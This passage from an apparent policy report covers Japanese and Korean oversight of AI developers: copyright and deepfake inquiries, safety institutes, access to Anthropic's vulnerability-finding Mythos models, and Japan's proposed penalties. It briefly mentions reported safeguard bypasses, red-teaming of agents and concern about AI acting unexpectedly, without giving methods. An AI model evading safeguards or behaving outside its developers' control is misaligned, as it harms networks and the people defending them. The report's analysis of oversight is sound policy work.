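Japan had made a similar request about copyright a few months earlier. OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, and users soon posted many clips online that resembled *Dragon Ball*, *Bleach* and *Spirited Away*. On 10 October, Kiuchi called anime and manga an irreplaceable treasure and said the government had urged OpenAI to respect copyright, according to The Decoder's *Japan warns OpenAI over Sora 2*.

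It is unclear whether the request to OpenAI counts as a use of Article 16. Neowin's *"Stop ripping off manga and anime," Japan's government warns OpenAI* discusses the provision's investigative powers in its account of the request. But the request went through the government's intellectual property office, which could have sent the same letter before the AI Promotion Act existed. In the deepfake case, by contrast, Kihara cited the Act.

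The next dispute concerned Seedance 2.0, a video generator from the Chinese company ByteDance. On 13 February 2026, Onoda said the government could not overlook the use of copyrighted material without permission. *Japan Minister Onoda Raps ByteDance's New AI Video Model* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that officials planned to establish the facts and seek improvements together with the company. *ByteDance faces Japan scrutiny over AI clips using copyrighted characters* (Kwaak, 2026) says the government "directed" ByteDance to act. Jiji Press' wording fits the law better, because officials could only ask the company to act.

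ByteDance promised stronger safeguards two days later. South China Morning Post's *ByteDance ‘strengthening safeguards’ after Seedance AI video controversy* (2026) describes the promise as a response to complaints from both Hollywood and governments. Disney, Netflix, Sony Pictures and other studios had sent ByteDance legal letters alleging copyright infringement, and Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) links the promise to this legal pressure. The studios could sue for damages, so their threat was more serious than the Japanese government's.

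Even after the promise, the Motion Picture Association, which represents the studios, wrote that Seedance was still producing infringing material and that the association needed "far more than general statements". Japan's government has the same problem when a company replies politely to administrative guidance but changes little.

In the Grok and Seedance cases, the harm was not specific to Japan, so Japan could benefit from pressure that others applied. Sora may have been different. Neowin quotes a Japanese critic who tried the app and got one popular anime character after another, while Mickey Mouse and Superman did not appear. One person's experiment is weak evidence, but if the pattern was general, OpenAI was protecting big American rights holders better than Japanese ones, and Japan could not rely on Hollywood's lawyers to fix the problem.

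### Which companies the government has named

Ministers have publicly named OpenAI, X and ByteDance in remarks about requests or products. Reports of the three cases do not describe a formal notice naming a company for causing harm or refusing to cooperate.

Onoda's statement about X is the closest Japan has come to publicly naming a company. She told reporters that the government had asked for immediate improvements and that the company had not responded. Officials had expected to name companies only after an investigation and guidance, but Onoda went public while the Cabinet Office was still waiting for answers.

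She had good reason to name X. The images were already public and clearly harmful, so her statement was a warning to the public as well as a complaint about X's silence. The statement probably did X little harm. Newspapers around the world had been writing about Grok for two weeks, and customers who had stayed through that coverage were unlikely to leave because X had not answered a letter from Tokyo. The case therefore provides little evidence about how well naming works against a company whose problem is still unknown.

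### Companies that did not cooperate

The government's working group admitted in its November 2026 outline that some companies had not cooperated with inquiries under Article 16. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026), a news report on the 18 November draft, notes that the group did not identify the companies or the inquiries. Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026) reports the same admission in the version presented on 27 November.

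X is an obvious candidate because it had not answered as of 16 January, but it may have answered later. The working group may also have meant inquiries that the government never announced.

The group also did not say how common refusals were. Two refusals would be a minor problem among a hundred inquiries but would mean that Article 16 hardly worked if there were only three. The group did not explain what it counted as a failure to cooperate either, which could mean ignoring a letter, answering half the questions, or declining to share one confidential document.

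The working group's admission of refusals is good evidence that Article 7's duty to cooperate does not reliably produce answers. The group had a reason to mention refusals because it was arguing for stronger powers, but the government had designed Article 16 on the assumption that companies would generally cooperate, and it gained nothing from exaggerating how often they refused. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* likewise describes the state's authority under the Act as reputedly weak.

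The government also chose not to name the companies publicly. It may have doubted that it could lawfully name a company only for declining a voluntary request, or it may have wanted to keep good relations while it drafted the amendment. A company deciding whether to ignore the next inquiry now knows that others did so without being named.

### Private test results

Officials could discover the harms in all three public cases without a company's help. Victims found altered photos of themselves, fans recognised the characters, and anyone with an account could enter a prompt and see the result. Officials could check a fix the same way, so Onoda could object that Grok's new restrictions were insufficient.

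Officials could also try prompts on the chatbot that often helps users break into computer networks, but a harmless answer would prove little. The developer's testers may have found the problem only after weeks of work, or with a version of the model that has fewer safeguards than the public one, so officials would have to ask for the test results.

The questions to X were the nearest equivalent in the public cases, because they concerned the company's own measures as well as its output. X had still not answered them when Onoda spoke, despite two weeks of criticism, and the answers would presumably have been less sensitive than a list of ways to misuse a model for hacking. A developer under no public pressure would have less reason to reply.

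The required changes also differ. xAI could block a type of image edit without withdrawing Grok, and the developer of a video generator can block it from drawing a famous character. A model's ability to find security flaws is harder to separate from its programming ability, which customers pay for, so reducing the danger might mean delaying the model or limiting who can use it.

No publicly reported request under Article 16 has concerned a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons, though one of the unidentified inquiries in the November outline may have. The working group wrote that concern about such misuse, and about AI behaving in unexpected ways, had grown since the start of 2026. It wanted the government to be able to collect information quickly when serious harm had occurred or was likely.

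### The ruling party's case for penalties

The AI subcommittee of the Liberal Democratic Party, which leads the government, had reached a similar view in the spring. On 23 April 2026, the Korean newspaper Asia Today, citing Japan's Yomiuri Shimbun, described the subcommittee's draft proposal. The subcommittee argued that the government had few ways to make companies report to it because the AI Promotion Act contained no penalties. It asked the government to consider more effective measures, including penalties for companies that did not respond.

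The party was mainly concerned with deepfakes and copyright. It wanted officials to investigate companies that repeatedly generate infringing content, and ask them how they prevent it and what data they trained on. It complained in particular about foreign services that produce images and videos resembling anime and manga characters.

The European Union can penalise companies that refuse to provide information under its AI Act. The party feared that without a similar penalty, Japan would find it harder than other governments to get the information it needed. A developer that receives questions from both the EU and Japan has a good reason to answer the EU first, and perhaps not to answer Japan at all.

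A company that wants good relations with Japan might volunteer routine documents it has already prepared for Brussels, since sending a copy to Tokyo may take little extra work. It has more reason to withhold embarrassing test results, because every additional government that receives them can ask further questions or leak them.

Korea's law is stronger but has a similar gap, since a company probably faces no fine for refusing an inspection. The party's proposed penalty for not reporting would help Japan close its own gap.

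The party published its final white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), on 19 May. It calls the AI Promotion Act a starting point and argues that regulation alone cannot make AI safe. The party also wants technical controls, such as model evaluations and audits, and better public understanding of AI.

### The code on training data

On 18 August 2026, an expert panel broadly approved a draft of another voluntary measure, a code on copyright, and the government adopted it a week later. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* reports that the code asks generative AI companies to publish an outline of how they train their models, what types of data they use and how they collect it. Users and rights holders can also ask whether the training data include material that could lead to copyright infringement, and a company should answer if certain conditions are met.

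The code covers foreign companies that offer AI in Japan, and it is not binding. A company that accepts all or part of it notifies the government and announces this on its website. Under the "comply or explain" method, which Jiji Press reported from the August panel meeting, the company then either follows the code or explains why it does not, for each principle.

Governments often use this method for corporate governance, where investors can sell their shares if they dislike an explanation. An illustrator who dislikes an AI company's explanation has no comparable option, except perhaps a lawsuit. The explanations could still help, because a rights holder who learns how a company collected its data can better judge whether to sue.

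The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, raised other problems with an earlier draft of the code in its January 2026 comments to Japan's Cabinet Office. It asked which article of the AI Promotion Act the code was based on, since the draft referred only to the Act's general purpose. It also said the standard for an acceptable explanation was unclear and asked for examples. It wanted to save companies work by letting them use their existing governance and financial reports instead of a new format.

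The code asks for much of the training information that the ruling party wanted in April, but only from companies that choose to accept the code. A developer that took its data from pirate sites has the best reason not to accept, because it has the most to hide. It would not have to explain its decision, since "comply or explain" applies only to companies that have accepted the code. When the government adopted the code on 25 August, Jiji Press named no company that had accepted it.

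## What the two safety institutes may do

Officials in Korea and Japan depend heavily on what developers tell them about their models. Each country has a safety institute that could reduce this dependence by testing models and studying their risks. But neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model, a document or a test result.

### Korea's institute

Korea's science ministry opened its AI Safety Institute on 27 November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. The institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded research body. When the institute opened, it signed agreements with 24 Korean companies, universities and research bodies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute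 in November* described plans for three research divisions, covering policy, evaluation and technology.

Korea's institute began with eight people on loan from ETRI. It planned to have 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. Britain's institute already had about 130 staff at the time and reportedly paid salaries of up to 200 million won (roughly $140,000), which made it easier to hire good researchers.

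Article 12 of the AI Basic Act gave the existing Korea AI Safety Institute a legal basis. According to Lee, the Act has the science minister establish, designate or operate an institute that researches and analyses safety risks and cooperates with others. The draft enforcement decree added rules on how the ministry designates and runs it, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The institute's *AI Safety Policy* page lists broader work, including responding to national security risks, advising companies on safety and assessing the impact of AI technology.

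Article 12 of Korea's AI Basic Act gives the country's safety institute mostly research and advisory tasks. ITIF wants the National Assembly to amend the article so that the institute can test AI systems already in use in high-impact fields, monitor failures and publish what it finds. ITIF also wants these tests to replace the computation threshold for high-performance AI.

Testing products in use would be an improvement because it would give the ministry evidence that did not come from the developer. But the tests would come too late to stop a dangerous release, and the institute can already test any public chatbot by opening an account. ITIF's proposal does not include a power to demand the developer's own test results or a version of the product with fewer safeguards.

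If the Korean institute finds a problem, it can easily report it to the authority that can act on it. According to DLA Piper, the science minister is responsible for both enforcing the AI Basic Act and operating the institute. If the institute's researchers found that the developer of a high-performance model had ignored a serious risk, the ministry could treat the finding as a sign of a violation and open an investigation under Article 40. It might even include the researchers in the investigation, since the Korea Legislation Research Institute lists an article on delegating authority and entrusting tasks to others.

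For a general chatbot outside both safety duties, the ministry could only raise the finding with the developer.

### Japan's institute

Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed 15 months later, does not mention the institute. According to the Cabinet Office's bill, the Act's four chapters cover general principles, basic measures, the national AI plan and the AI Strategic Headquarters.

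The role of Japan's AI safety institute comes from government policy. On 19 December 2025, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party published an urgent proposal to strengthen the institute, with Britain's institute as the benchmark. The party wanted the staff to grow quickly from 30 to 60, starting with money from that year's supplementary budget. Under the proposal, every ministry would send someone to work at the institute, which could pay experts more than ordinary civil servants earn. The party also wanted the Cabinet Office to share responsibility for the institute and, together with the economy ministry, to give it a stable operating grant.

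The party's most ambitious goal was for developers worldwide to commission the institute to test frontier models before announcing or releasing them. But a company that commissions a test normally decides what the tester may examine and who sees the report, so the government would need to negotiate those terms. A developer would also need a reason to choose an institute with 30 employees over a larger one.

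The government accepted much of this within days. The AI Basic Plan, which the Cabinet approved on 23 December, set the same British benchmark and called for roughly doubling the staff immediately. A staff of 60 would still be less than half the size of the British institute's staff in 2024.

In April 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office published a more detailed list of proposed tasks for the country's institute. It would write safety guidelines, develop tests for fields such as health care and finance, and help build a system of independent certification. It would evaluate new products from companies that have signed a memorandum of cooperation with it, starting with language models and moving on to AI agents and robots. It would also give technical support to inquiries under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, for example on deepfakes, copyright or discriminatory hiring software.

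Members of the government's working group doubted that the institute had enough people for all this. One thought it should set priorities and a timetable, and that the Cabinet Office might have to take over work such as explaining AI risks to the public. Another questioned whether the institute's remit should include national security, beyond technical support.

Under the April proposals, findings about cyberattacks would go to the national cybersecurity office, the National Security Secretariat and the defence and economy ministries. Findings relevant to Article 16 would go to the officials running the inquiry, who could only advise the developer. A ministry could do more if the product fell under a law it enforces, such as one on medical devices.

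| | Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | November 2024 | February 2024 |
| Host | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency |
| Basis | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | Government policy, including the AI Basic Plan |
| Staff | About 30 planned in 2024 | 30 in December 2025, with a target of 60 |
| Power to demand models or documents | None | None |
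| Who can act on a finding | The science ministry, by investigation and order | The Cabinet Office, by advice |

### Access through agreements

Neither institute has the power to demand access, so both rely on agreements. Korea's government has cooperation arrangements with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to DigitalToday (2026). The government signed the Anthropic arrangement on 18 June 2026.

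Anthropic says the agreement covers testing model safety in Korean with the Korean institute, and exchanging information on cyber threats that use AI. Asia Today reports that the two sides also plan to red-team autonomous agents, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave.

Korean-language testing is a good subject for voluntary cooperation because it is useful to both the institute and the developer. A safeguard that works in English may fail in another language, and a Korean team is well placed to notice. The developer gets this expertise for free, with little bad publicity. The published terms do not guarantee the institute access to a model before release or to the developer's own test results.

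Japan's April proposals depend on the same kind of consent, since the institute would evaluate new products only from companies that had signed with it. A developer that expected a bad result could decline to sign, or sign and then offer a less sensitive product.

Cooperation with other countries' institutes could fill some of the gaps. Japan's institute belongs to an international network that includes Britain, the United States and Canada. Under the April proposals, it would share good practice, newly found vulnerabilities and incident reports with the other members. This gives a small institute an inexpensive way to learn about tests it could not run itself. But a foreign institute that had confidential access to a model may not be allowed to share the details.

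### Why Mythos alarmed both governments

The release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 showed how much these arrangements could achieve when a government urgently wanted to examine a model. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and limited access to about 50 organisations because the model was unusually good at finding software flaws. Asia Today reported that it found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and wrote working code to exploit them, without constant human help.

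Banks, power companies and ministries in Korea and Japan use the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else. An attacker with a model that can find software flaws could break in through one that the software's maker didn't yet know about. Organisations without access to the model had reason to worry about falling behind, because defenders who had it could find such flaws first.

Anthropic's early partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own systems, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *앤트로픽, AI 보안모델 '미토스' 접속기관 확대*. Anthropic expected several other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

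Some security researchers thought Anthropic had oversold Mythos. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026). If small models can do much of the same work, the danger is harder to contain because attackers would not need Mythos.

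A safety institute could have helped settle this by comparing Mythos with smaller models on the same software, but its staff would have needed access to Mythos.

### Who got access to Mythos

The US government learned about the model before any Asian government did. Before the announcement, Anthropic briefed the US Commerce Department and the American cybersecurity agency, and the National Security Agency received access. According to HWSW's Hungarian news report *Az EU is hozzáférhet az Anthropic Mythoshoz*, Britain was for some time the only country outside the United States to have the model.

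Korean officials met Anthropic on 11 May, about five weeks after the announcement. The science ministry brought the foreign ministry, the intelligence service, financial regulators and the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), according to DigitalToday (2026). The Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues* (2026) reported that Kim Myuhng-joo, the safety institute's director, also took part. The science ministry asked Anthropic to share information before disclosing flaws in major systems, so that Korea could prepare.

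The request was sensible because once a flaw becomes public, attackers can try to exploit it on every computer that doesn't yet have the fix. Early notice would have helped Korean defenders even if they never used the model. But the ministry made the request as one of Anthropic's potential partners, and the AI Basic Act gave it no right to such notice.

On 2 June, Anthropic expanded its security programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The Korean members reportedly included Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and SK Telecom, all of them investors in Anthropic. The science ministry confirmed that KISA had joined, according to Reuters' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*. The reports do not list the safety institute among the members.

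Japan sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model through the US government. Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama on 12 May that the Japanese government and Japanese companies would get access within two weeks. Jiji Press' *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos* reported that three days later, an Anthropic executive met Masaaki Taira, who leads the ruling party's work on cybersecurity, and promised to cooperate.

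Banks were Japan's main concern. The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic's latest AI* reported that the country's three largest banks expected to receive the model. On 22 May, before they had it, the financial regulator told institutions to treat the threat as a matter for top management and to consider shutting down systems if other defences failed.

Access came on 2 June, a week later than Bessent had promised. Katayama said Japan was "very grateful" and described the model as a way to prepare for threats to the financial industry, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. She mentioned the government and several financial institutions, but the report mentions no role for Japan's safety institute.

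Both governments obtained Mythos about eight weeks after its announcement, and neither used its AI law to get it. They also received it for a different purpose than a safety institute would have. Glasswing members use Mythos to find and fix software flaws. A safety evaluation would also test whether the model's safeguards hold up against a determined user and whether the model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. KISA could use Mythos for months to protect Korean networks without learning much about either issue.

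### The American restrictions in June

Korea's access lasted less than two weeks. Anthropic announced two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using them, citing national security, and Anthropic immediately suspended both for every user, according to a June 2026 report by the Daiwa Institute of Research, a Japanese think tank. *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls* (Hong, 2026) reported that the order effectively shut out the Korean agencies and companies that had just joined Glasswing.

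According to The Korea Times, Anthropic said American officials believed users could bypass a safeguard meant to stop them from finding security flaws. Safety institutes exist to check such claims, but the Korean and Japanese institutes could not test the newest models while the order was in force, so their governments had to either accept the American judgment or guess whether it was right.

Korea signed its agreement with Anthropic six days into the ban. Anthropic's Chris Ciauri said at the ceremony that the company was in active contact with American officials to resolve the problem, according to 세계일보. He could not promise more because the company no longer controlled whether its Korean partners could use the models covered by their agreement.

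The United States eased the order for its own organisations first. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reported that more than 100 American companies and institutions regained access to Mythos 5 in late June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter allowing this that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026).

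On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the repeated policy changes as harmful to global safety and governance. The ban lasted 18 days, but a Korean or Japanese bank that had planned its defences around Mythos 5 could not have known it would be so short.

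HWSW reports that, besides the order, Anthropic needed special permission from the US government to share Mythos with the European Union, and that the government generally opposed giving the model to foreign parties. Bessent's promise to Japan fits this account, since a treasury secretary would have little need to announce access that Anthropic could grant on its own.

The episode unsettled the institutes. Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, reported that delegates at a meeting in Seoul wanted the US government to share relevant information before taking similar action again. Kim told Yoo that tighter American and Chinese controls could leave other countries at a strategic disadvantage.

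One response is to build domestic alternatives. During the ban, the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI launched a model that it positioned as a substitute for Anthropic's, according to *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026). A good domestic model would make another cut-off less disruptive, but it would not help officials learn what the American models can do, and attackers may get hold of those models or similar ones anyway.

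### The July 2026 revision of Japan's plan

Japan's Cabinet adopted a revised AI Basic Plan on 14 July, less than seven months after the original. Asia Today describes Mythos as the direct trigger for the revision. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity*, the revised plan calls for Japan to work with foreign agencies and AI developers to strengthen its safety institute significantly. The plan also warns against relying too much on particular countries or companies for AI.

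Those two aims conflict. The institute needs foreign developers and agencies to let it examine the best models, which makes it more dependent on them in the short term. Developing Japanese models could reduce that dependence, but only slowly.

Under a June draft reported by Asia Today, the institute would evaluate how well AI models perform tasks relevant to cybersecurity, and the government would use the results to press software makers to fix their products faster. This would be useful even without any power over AI developers. If the institute found that a model could exploit a common type of flaw, a Japanese software company could repair its own product without waiting for the developer to change the model.

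Under the final plan, Japan also aims to strengthen cybersecurity at critical infrastructure operators and to use advanced AI to defend the finance, electricity and telecoms sectors. These measures address the targets of an attack, which Japan can regulate directly, but do less to address the AI models, for which the plan relies on cooperation.

Korea's closest equivalent, its AI action plan of February 2026, predates Mythos. The plan, from the presidential AI council and the science ministry, contains 99 tasks, several of them on security. The National Intelligence Service is to set up red-teaming of public-sector AI with private security firms and ethical hackers by mid-2027. By the end of 2026, the science ministry is to support a private-sector centre for sharing information about AI threats and arrange regular checks of the country's own AI models.

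The plan thus gives the intelligence service much of the work on AI security, though the service may get involved in private-sector cases only when the responsible ministry requests it. After Mythos appeared, Korea mostly added partnerships. Besides Glasswing and the June agreement, it decided to join a similar OpenAI security programme. The partnerships gave Korean defenders better tools but did not change Article 12 or the institute's lack of powers.

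### Candour and consent

A serious argument for not giving a safety institute enforcement powers is that developers may speak more openly to researchers who cannot fine them. They may also let those researchers try an unfinished model or read notes about a failed test, whereas lawyers would probably vet every document before it reached a regulator. To test a model well, researchers also need the developer's engineers to explain how it works, and a legal demand for documents does little to get them that explanation.

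Britain's experience supports this up to a point. Its institute tested Anthropic's models before release through voluntary cooperation, and it had access to Mythos while other foreign governments were still asking for it. Korea's and Japan's institutes might get similar access if they became as skilled.

In September 2026, however, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of such tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic did not explain why, and British officials feared that American developers were becoming protectionist (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). An institute that copies the British model at half the size could lose access in the same way.

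The argument that developers' candour compensates for an institute's lack of powers is also weaker in Korea than in Britain, because the Korean institute answers to the minister who enforces the AI Basic Act. A developer that shows the institute's researchers a bad result has to consider that the ministry might open an investigation. Japan's institute would have a milder version of this problem if it supported inquiries under Article 16, and the wider role proposed in the November 2026 outline could make developers more cautious still. Both institutes therefore risk losing some of that candour.

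Clear rules on what the institute passes on would help. An agreement could let its researchers keep ordinary test results confidential but require them to report an immediate danger to the public. The ministry could keep the power to demand a model or a document and use it when a developer refused to cooperate. That power might make developers somewhat less open, but an institute that sees only what a developer is willing to show will probably miss the most worrying results.

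Even a legal power would not guarantee access. The European Union can penalise developers under its AI Act, but its cybersecurity agency received Mythos 5 only in September, after negotiations, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Anthropic had a newer version by then. The comparison is imperfect because that agency does not enforce the AI Act, but a Korean or Japanese demand would face the same obstacle if Washington objected. An American developer is unlikely to break a US export order to satisfy a foreign ministry.

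## Japan's plan to add orders and penalties

Japan's government wants to add binding powers to the optional requests of Article 16. The outline its working group presented on 27 November 2026 would let officials demand reports from providers of high-performance AI, order them to improve their safeguards and penalise them for refusing. The government plans a public consultation on the proposal and expects to submit a bill to the Diet, Japan's parliament, in its 2027 ordinary session.

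### How the working group reached its outline

Some members of the group had considered such a law for years. Tonomura, Okada and colleagues (2024) wrote *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* ("Draft on legal governance to promote responsible AI") for a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. They reviewed foreign rules on frontier models and asked whether Japan needed its own. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act the next year without such rules. Three of the draft's five authors now sit on the seven-member working group.

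By the summer of 2026, official advisers were more open to regulation. Ochiai, Nakamuro and colleagues (2026), all members of the government's regulatory reform council, argued in *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* ("Opinion on regulatory reform for the AI era") that modernising regulation should include new or stronger rules where the risk justifies them. The government then promised in its revised AI Basic Plan of July to review the AI Promotion Act continually, as One Asia Lawyers noted.

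The working group first met on 28 October. Its chair, Joji Shishido, is a professor at the University of Tokyo. The other members are two academics, two lawyers, the head of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, a large business federation. According to 日本時事新聞, members said that voluntary inquiries under Article 16 worked in some cases and failed in others, and that it might be time to require some disclosures by law.

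Members also found gaps in what Article 16 covers. One asked whether officials could demand a report when harm was only likely. Another pointed out that industry laws mostly regulate how companies use AI, leaving model development and testing without rules.

On 11 November, the Cabinet Office showed the group a first draft. The office divided AI into four categories by capability and type of risk, and saw a strong need for binding law in only one, highly capable AI that creates certain serious risks. Existing laws and guidelines would cover the other three. SBS, citing the Japanese newspaper Mainichi, reported that the purpose was to be able to punish companies that ignore requests to correct a serious threat to safety or security.

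The group considered a fuller version in writing on 18 November. After the outline was presented, Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister at the Cabinet Office, said the rules should let the state gather enough information about AI when necessary or in an emergency, according to VOV's Vietnamese news report *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*.

### The five elements

The outline would put five things into law:

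- a duty to take safety measures
- reports of serious harm, and answers when officials demand information
- official recommendations and orders
- penalties for breaching the reporting duty or an order
- a larger role for Japan's safety institute

The safety measures concern cyberattacks, attacks with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and AI that behaves unexpectedly. Providers would have to make their AI refuse questions on topics such as hacking methods or making biological weapons, according to IT之家, which cited Japan's Kyodo news agency. They would also have to prevent the AI from taking actions such as breaking into another company's servers on its own. Infobae adds that providers may have to verify the identity or other attributes of people who use AI with strong hacking abilities.

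The government would put the technical details in guidelines so that it could change them as models improve. This is sensible, but a company may learn little from the bill itself about how strong its safeguards must be.

A provider would have to notify the government when it found serious harm or a concrete risk of it. That goes further than the Korean ministry's draft notice, which would not cover a bad test result. If a provider's private tests showed that its chatbot often helped hackers, Japanese officials could call this a concrete risk even before anyone attacked a network. The provider could reply that every capable model fails some tests, so a useful law would need to define "concrete".

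If officials considered a provider's safeguards too weak, they would first recommend a correction. If the provider ignored the recommendation without a valid reason, they could order it to comply.

The outline contains only indirect penalties. The working group wanted to penalise companies only for ignoring the government, and rejected penalties for what they do or fail to do in AI research and use. Its 18 November wording was inconsistent about when the penalties would apply. One passage applied them to companies that ignored a demand for information or a recommendation, while the list of five elements applied them to companies that breached the reporting duty or an order. The 27 November version partly resolved this by requiring an order before any penalty for poor safeguards.

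The fifth element would expand the safety institute's work, but the group did not say how far. The institute might carry out technical investigations for the government. It would need many more staff to do this well.

### An invented incident

Suppose an American developer's chatbot has three million users in Japan and the amended law covers it. Criminals use the chatbot to break into an Osaka hospital group's network, and the group has to cancel operations for two days. The table shows how the proposed sequence would apply to the developer, using invented dates.

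| Date | What happens | Can the government penalise the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The attack succeeds, partly because the chatbot's safeguards are weak | No |
| 3 March | The developer finds the criminals' conversations in its records and tells nobody | Unclear |
| 20 March | Officials hear about the chatbot from the hospitals and demand the records and safety tests | Yes, if the developer does not answer |
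| 15 April | After reading the answers, officials recommend stronger safeguards | No, even if the developer ignores them |
| 20 May | Officials order the developer to strengthen the safeguards | Yes, if it disobeys |

The developer first becomes clearly open to a penalty when it ignores the demand of 20 March. By then, it has had weak safeguards and concealed a serious incident. A developer that answers the demand fully and then obeys the order pays no penalty, however much harm the hospitals suffered.

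The silence from 3 March is the hardest step to judge. The 18 November list included penalties for breaching the reporting duty, which covers both incident reports and answers to officials. But Infobae's account of the later text limits penalties to companies that disobey an order or a request for reports. If that account is complete, a developer could hide an incident without penalty until officials heard about it from someone else and requested a report.

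The bill should close this gap by penalising companies that knowingly fail to report serious harm. The group objected to direct penalties on research and use of AI, so its objection would not apply to a penalty for failing to tell the government about, for example, an attack on a hospital.

The sequence could also be too slow. Criminals might use the same method on other hospitals between March and May, while officials wait for answers and then for a response to their recommendation. At the first meeting, members raised the possibility of emergency orders, and of direct penalties where public safety was at stake. One existing model is Japan's Personal Information Protection Act, which normally requires a recommendation before an order but allows the privacy regulator to order urgent measures immediately when someone has seriously harmed people's rights.

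The developer might also have a good reason to resist the recommendation. Security staff looking for flaws in their own networks ask a chatbot many of the same questions as criminals do, so a strict filter would block both. Verifying users' identities could help, since the developer could then answer a hospital's security team and refuse an anonymous account.

The amendment would not compensate the hospitals. A separate government panel, also chaired by Shishido, began work on 24 November on liability and relief for damage from AI and aims to report as early as June 2027, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability*.

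### Which companies the amendment would cover

To fall under the law, a service would have to be capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm, and people in Japan would have to use it to a certain extent. 日本時事新聞 reports that the working group wrote that foreign services that meet both conditions should "naturally" be covered. Jiji Press thought the government had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, and other reports also name Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

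The group wanted to consider exempting specialised services whose design limits the risk. It was also cautious about imposing the full duty on companies that build another firm's AI into their own products. For example, a bank that offers customers an assistant based on an American model would probably not have the full duty, because the model's provider can take the safety measures. People and companies that only use AI would face no penalties under the amendment.

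Basing the law's scope on use in Japan makes it easier for a foreign company to tell whether it has duties there, but it works poorly for cyberattacks. A criminal in another country could attack a Japanese hospital with a model that almost nobody in Japan uses, and the developer might have no duty to report the attack to the Japanese government.

Members at the first meeting also raised the problem of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The outline places its duties on whoever provides AI as a service. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, officials have no service provider to question, and the user may have removed the developer's safeguards.

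The amendment would also have done little to help in Japan's most public dispute so far, in which X failed to answer questions about sexual images made with Grok. If that happened again, officials would still have to rely on Article 16, unless they could connect the questions to one of the serious risks the amendment covers. The Liberal Democratic Party's AI subcommittee asked for penalties in April mainly because of deepfakes and copyright, Asia Today reported. The working group left both to existing laws and guidelines.

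### The capability threshold

The group has not decided how to measure capability, but training computation is one option. The group's papers compare the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations with the threshold of 10^26 in California and other American states.

Both figures match the laws, but the laws use them differently. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra safety duties. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it is equally capable. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a frontier model by computation alone and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

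California's threshold would be a poor choice for Japan. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in the company's statement of 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. With that threshold, the amendment could miss most new models from one of the two companies Jiji Press believes it is aimed at. The European threshold would probably cover more of them, but in October members of the group expected the computation needed to keep falling, and they suggested measuring capabilities as well.

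A threshold combined with a power to designate other models, as in the EU, would suit Japan better than a threshold alone. But officials would need test results to use that power, and the outline lets them demand information only from companies the law already covers. The bill could solve this by letting them ask any large provider for the results they need to decide whether its model qualifies.

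### Reporting deadlines and inspections

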